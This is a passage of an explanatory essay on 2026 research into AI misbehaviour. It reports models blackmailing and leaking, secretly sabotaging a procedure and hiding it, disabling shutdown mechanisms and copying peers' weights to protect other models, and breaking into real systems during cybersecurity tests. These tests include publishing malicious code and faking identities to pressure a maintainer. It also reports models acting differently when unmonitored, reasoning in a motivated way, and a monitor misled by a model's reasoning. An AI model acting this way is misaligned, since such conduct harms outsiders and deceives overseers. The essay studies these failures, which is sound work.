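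Direct instructions were less effective than in the shutdown study. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%, and telling it not to disclose confidential information cut leaks from 96% to 75%. These instructions prohibited particular actions but did not resolve the conflict, whereas DeepMind's most effective prompt specified which of two instructions took priority. This may partly explain why it worked better, though the scenarios and models also differed.

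According to *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic had reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests by 2026, but the paper's new search for failures found others. In one simulation, an AI research team planned to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, although the team's AI assistant objected. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them, for example by replacing the data with zeros so that the procedure ran but did nothing. Ten of the other eleven models never intervened secretly. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by such figures, because they developed the scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have led the other models to intervene secretly too.

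### Models that protect other models

Google DeepMind published further research on prompts in March 2026. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers found earlier demonstrations of self-preservation depended largely on language that stressed the importance of achieving the goal. Scheming and sabotage fell to almost nothing without such language, which businesses hardly ever use in their prompts.

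A few weeks later, a team led by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song reported a finding that this doesn't easily explain. In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a model is given a routine job that, if done properly, will lead to another AI being shut down. For example, it might score the other AI's answers, knowing that a low average means removal. Or it might move files off an old server, with instructions to leave behind anything last updated before 2025, which includes the other AI's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Nothing in the instructions asks it to protect the other AI, and it learns about their past dealings only from a file or a memory note.

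All the models in the study sometimes protected their peers. Kahn reports some of the highest figures. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism for a trusted peer in 99.7% of trials, and Gemini 3 Pro copied a peer's weights to safety in up to 97%. Gemini 3 Pro once changed the date on the file so that it would qualify for transfer. Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to refuse openly, arguing that its peer deserved an appeal.

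Loyalty to an assigned goal can't explain this result, because the models spoiled their task to prevent a shutdown, whereas in the maths test they resisted a shutdown to finish their task. Song told Kahn that the prompts did not stress the task's importance. However, the prompts were not quite neutral. *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models*, a follow-up by the same team, reproduces a standard passage that told the models to keep working until they had no further actions to take, and that they did not need permission. That encourages persistence and independence, but it gives no reason to save another model.

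The follow-up also tests less dramatic explanations. In one experiment, company policy states that every file on a server is due for deletion and no longer needed. The researchers compare how often a model rescues its peer's weights with how often it rescues a customer database. Similar rates would suggest a general reluctance to lose valuable files, while a higher rate for the weights would suggest that the model is responding to something about the peer.

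An independent replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, replaced the AI being graded with a human employee who had the same history of cooperation and would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the researchers found no significant difference between how much the models protected people and how much they protected AIs. The tendency might therefore be closer to a reluctance to harm a colleague, and "loyal to other AIs" is probably the wrong name for it. Many developers would want this reluctance in some form, although here it led the models to deceive the people they worked for.

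The replication supports the direction of the original effect, since models protected trusted peers more than distrusted ones in most scenarios, but the exact rates are less certain. The rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. When Song's team reran that model with its own unchanged set-up, it also got different rates, perhaps because Google had changed the model or the service that runs it. More reasoning increased the copying of weights in Gemini 3 Flash and reduced it in GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5.

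The replication also tested a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, at three successive stages of training. Its total rate of peer-protecting behaviour barely changed, at 16.3%, 17.5% and 15.1%, but the rate of copying weights fell from 9.1% to 2.8% and the rate of behaving differently when unmonitored rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A tester who checked only for copied weights would have concluded that training was removing the tendency. With one small model, the steady total could be a coincidence, but it would also be expected if training changed the form of the tendency and left its strength about the same.

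## The 2026 cybersecurity test incidents: a revised explanation

If a false belief explains what a system did, correcting the belief should change what it does. The parcel robot passes this test, since it goes the other way when a sensor reports a blocked corridor. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed several break-ins by its models to false beliefs. It then tested that explanation and withdrew it within six weeks.

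The models were taking capture-the-flag tests, in which a model has to get into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of data, the flag. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that supplied the tests, they were in fact online. After reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic reported three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026):

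| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the systems were real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Considered that the internet might be real, then decided that it was simulated |
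| An internal research model | Broke into an outside organisation's system after its own target became unreachable | Eventually recognised a real company and stopped |

In July, Anthropic explained that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It therefore considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't act as their developers intend. This explanation never fitted Opus 4.7 very well, because it knew that it had reached a real company. Anthropic also admitted that Mythos 5 had gone further than it should have, whatever the model believed.

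In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) named two faults in the models themselves. One was biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic regretted its earlier claims about Claude's beliefs, which it had "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It also disclosed a fourth incident, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. That model tried eight times to abandon a task it could no longer complete, but a fault in the test software kept it going.

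Both explanations come from Anthropic, which trained the models. METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to the transcripts and to Anthropic's staff, but it doesn't appear to have published its findings as of early December. A METR review from October, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, concerns a different document.

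### Editing the evidence

To find out why Mythos 5 acted as it did, Anthropic restarted its run from two points in the record, edited what it had just read, and let it continue for a few turns. At the second point, the model was about to commit to publishing the package. When the edits gave stronger signs that the internet was real, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, the same as without the edits.

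This result alone doesn't prove that belief was irrelevant. The parcel robot kept to its route after a report from a poor sensor because its belief in a blockage stayed below the threshold for switching corridors. Mythos 5 may also have had a threshold, and a very high one. When the researchers added a line explicitly stating that the machine Mythos 5 had reached was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

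So the model's belief did affect what it did, but it stopped only when it was almost certain it would do harm. Acting on a belief can still be reckless, as when someone fires a rifle at a passer-by because they think it is probably unloaded.

Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of information:

| What the researchers added | Runs in which Opus 4.7 still accessed the real company's systems |
|---|---|
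| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Evidence that the company was real made no difference, since the model already knew that, but evidence about permission did. In nearly all of the remaining 23%, it only read pages or data. A false belief therefore explains Opus 4.7's behaviour better than Mythos 5's, provided the belief is about authorisation. But Opus 4.7 had done almost nothing to check that belief. In replays of key moments, it questioned in its reasoning whether it had permission only 1.5% of the time. When asked directly, it said in 75% of its answers that it was authorised, but when the researchers then asked who had authorised it, it conceded every time that nobody had.

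The internal research model had seemed the best behaved of the three, and in July Anthropic had cautiously suggested that more advanced models might respond more appropriately. But the model's decision to stop turned out to be unusual. When Anthropic replayed the run from the point where the model had recognised the company, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always did so if the researchers began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real, and never if they replaced the company's name with a fictional one.

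Adding an action also changed what this model did. When its instructions included a way to end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every run within four turns of losing its target. The original instructions did not include this option, which made the model more likely to look for other targets.

Anthropic also inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, and 40% of the time when three turns of its own work followed the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues a plan mainly because it has already begun it.

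### Testing what a model says it believes

The evidence for biased reasoning comes partly from a test in which Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the output of each action from the run, one at a time and without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 had clearly treated 1% as signs of the real internet. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the rest were real.

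Some of that gap may be reasonable. Nobody had told the fresh copies that they were in a simulation, and a good simulation would produce outputs that look real. But enough contrary evidence should change even a strong initial belief. Suppose the instructions justified only a 1% chance that the internet was real, and each new sign was three times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Five independent signs would turn odds of 1 to 99 into 243 to 99, a probability of 71%.

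Mythos 5 moved in the opposite direction. The researchers paused its run at many points and asked it whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that they might, but by the time it published the package, it almost never did. Some of its reasons were plainly bad. For example, it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that somebody had staged them, although the year really was 2026.

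Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question, and in 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not see. When it admitted some risk, they asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or did less in only 7%. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered this to 2% or less when asked why it was continuing. Anthropic argues that contradictory answers can't all be honest reports of a belief, but a belief might change under questioning.

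A stated belief is therefore another behaviour to explain. It varies with the wording of the question, the expected audience and what the model has just done, and it may have little connection with what the model does next. In the maze, for example, a model correctly said that a direction was blocked and then tried to go that way. To explain an action by a stated belief, researchers have to change the relevant information and see whether the action changes too.

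Anthropic also looked for the belief in the model's internal activity, using a tool that turns patterns of activity into written descriptions. It examined 234 actions for which Mythos 5 had called the environment simulated in its reasoning. For 44 of them (19%), the tool's descriptions indicated that the environment was real. The tool can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive on its own. Other descriptions included phrases such as "building a justification for continuing". These might reveal a hidden motive, but might equally be a fair summary of the text, since the model was writing a justification at the time.

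A safeguard can also fail if it relies on a model's explanation of its own actions. Anthropic ran the record of the Mythos 5 incident through one of its monitors, which uses another model to look for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it treated Mythos 5's reasoning as evidence that nothing real was at stake. When the researchers removed the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

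### The UK incident

The UK's AI Security Institute had a separate incident in July, during tests in which it had deliberately given models internet access, so a false statement that they were offline can't explain what happened. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of its 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused to accept the code.

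UK AISI's *Incident Report* found that no real-world harm resulted and listed several contributing causes. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but the model also went out of bounds in runs where it had the instructions it needed. Nobody had told the model to leave outsiders alone, because AISI had not thought that models with alignment training needed to be told. In August, AISI was still unsure when, or to what extent, the model had understood that it was affecting the real world.

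Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In October, Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI published an investigation of whether this belief explained the attack. During a long run, software periodically replaces the model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from when Mythos 5 was about to submit its code and added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then either asked the model about the situation or let it resume the task while another program supplied invented responses, so that nothing reached the internet.

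After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. It usually refrained only when the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and even then it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

The position of a warning may matter as much as its content. This may help explain why one blunt line stopped Mythos 5 in Anthropic's experiment, while 16 clarifications failed in AISI's. Anthropic's reminder was in the latest text the model had read, and the model had not yet published anything. Even so, the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. The 16 clarifications were scattered through a long summary of an attack already under way.

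Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. One was that a proper exercise would never require an attack on a real stranger, so the maintainer could not be real. This assumes that the exercise required the attack. Another was that the project matched the theme of the exercise, but the model had found the project by searching for that theme. Every clearly invalid reason the researchers observed favoured the conclusion that would let the model carry on. Less capable Claude models gave fewer such reasons, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that the motive is to complete the task.

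Other models were also inconsistent, but how inconsistent they seemed depended on the question they were asked. Six of the seven models tested often attacked in circumstances where they answered that an attack would harm real people. When the question was instead whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### Repeating the incidents in simulation

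A few incidents can't show how often a model behaves this way, so both organisations built simulated versions. Anthropic used cybersecurity tasks whose only solution was out of bounds, and counted runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios and counted runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

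| Model | Any severely harmful action (Anthropic) | Attempted delivery of malicious code (AISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

The two columns measure different things, and Anthropic's rates are probably too high because the program that ran its scenarios was set up to provoke bad behaviour. Mythos 5 is far above the others in both columns.

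In every harmful run of Anthropic's version, the model believed at least part of the situation was fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computer systems were real but decided that the people were bots or actors. This time, the model was right that the environment was simulated, so the results don't establish whether it would also attack real people.

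Järviniemi and colleagues nevertheless recommend treating bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, even if the model says that nothing is real, because models have said this while attacking real people. They also cite OpenAI's finding that, in 0.76% of the company's real internal use, a model reasoned that it was in a simulation.

Some of the low rates in AISI's scenarios are less reassuring than they look. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Opus 5.5 tried to deliver malicious code, but Opus 5.5 mostly said this would be harmful or out of scope, whereas GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's rate might rise if those obstacles were removed.

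### Why newer models did better

Anthropic also replayed the recorded incidents with different models, which keeps the information the same and changes only the system that receives it. At the point where Mythos 5 had committed itself to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to go on in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. Differences in information can't explain this, so the models must differ in their tendencies. But these tendencies depend on the situation. At the point where the internal research model had begun attacking outside systems, Opus 5 almost never declined. (In each case it was continuing another model's work, which may not show what it would have done from the start.)

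Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to training. It had developed tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without, and released the version without them, partly because employees found it much more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from partway through training and continued training it with a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the copy's average fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, while the released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. Anthropic still doesn't know why the problem was so severe in Mythos 5.

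Järviniemi and colleagues are less sure that the newer models are better aligned, because those models are also better at recognising tests. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 wrote in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. The newer models might behave as badly as Mythos 5 in a situation they took to be real. Both explanations could be partly right, although XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents them as a disagreement between the two organisations.

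Anthropic's training experiment is the best evidence for its view because Anthropic changed the training and measured the result. But the experiment doesn't exclude AISI's explanation, because practice on deliberately impossible tasks could also teach a model to recognise tests built around them. Researchers could check this by comparing how often the versions with and without the extra training suspect a test. If the version with the extra training didn't suspect tests more often but still reasoned with less bias, greater awareness of tests would be an unlikely explanation for the improvement.
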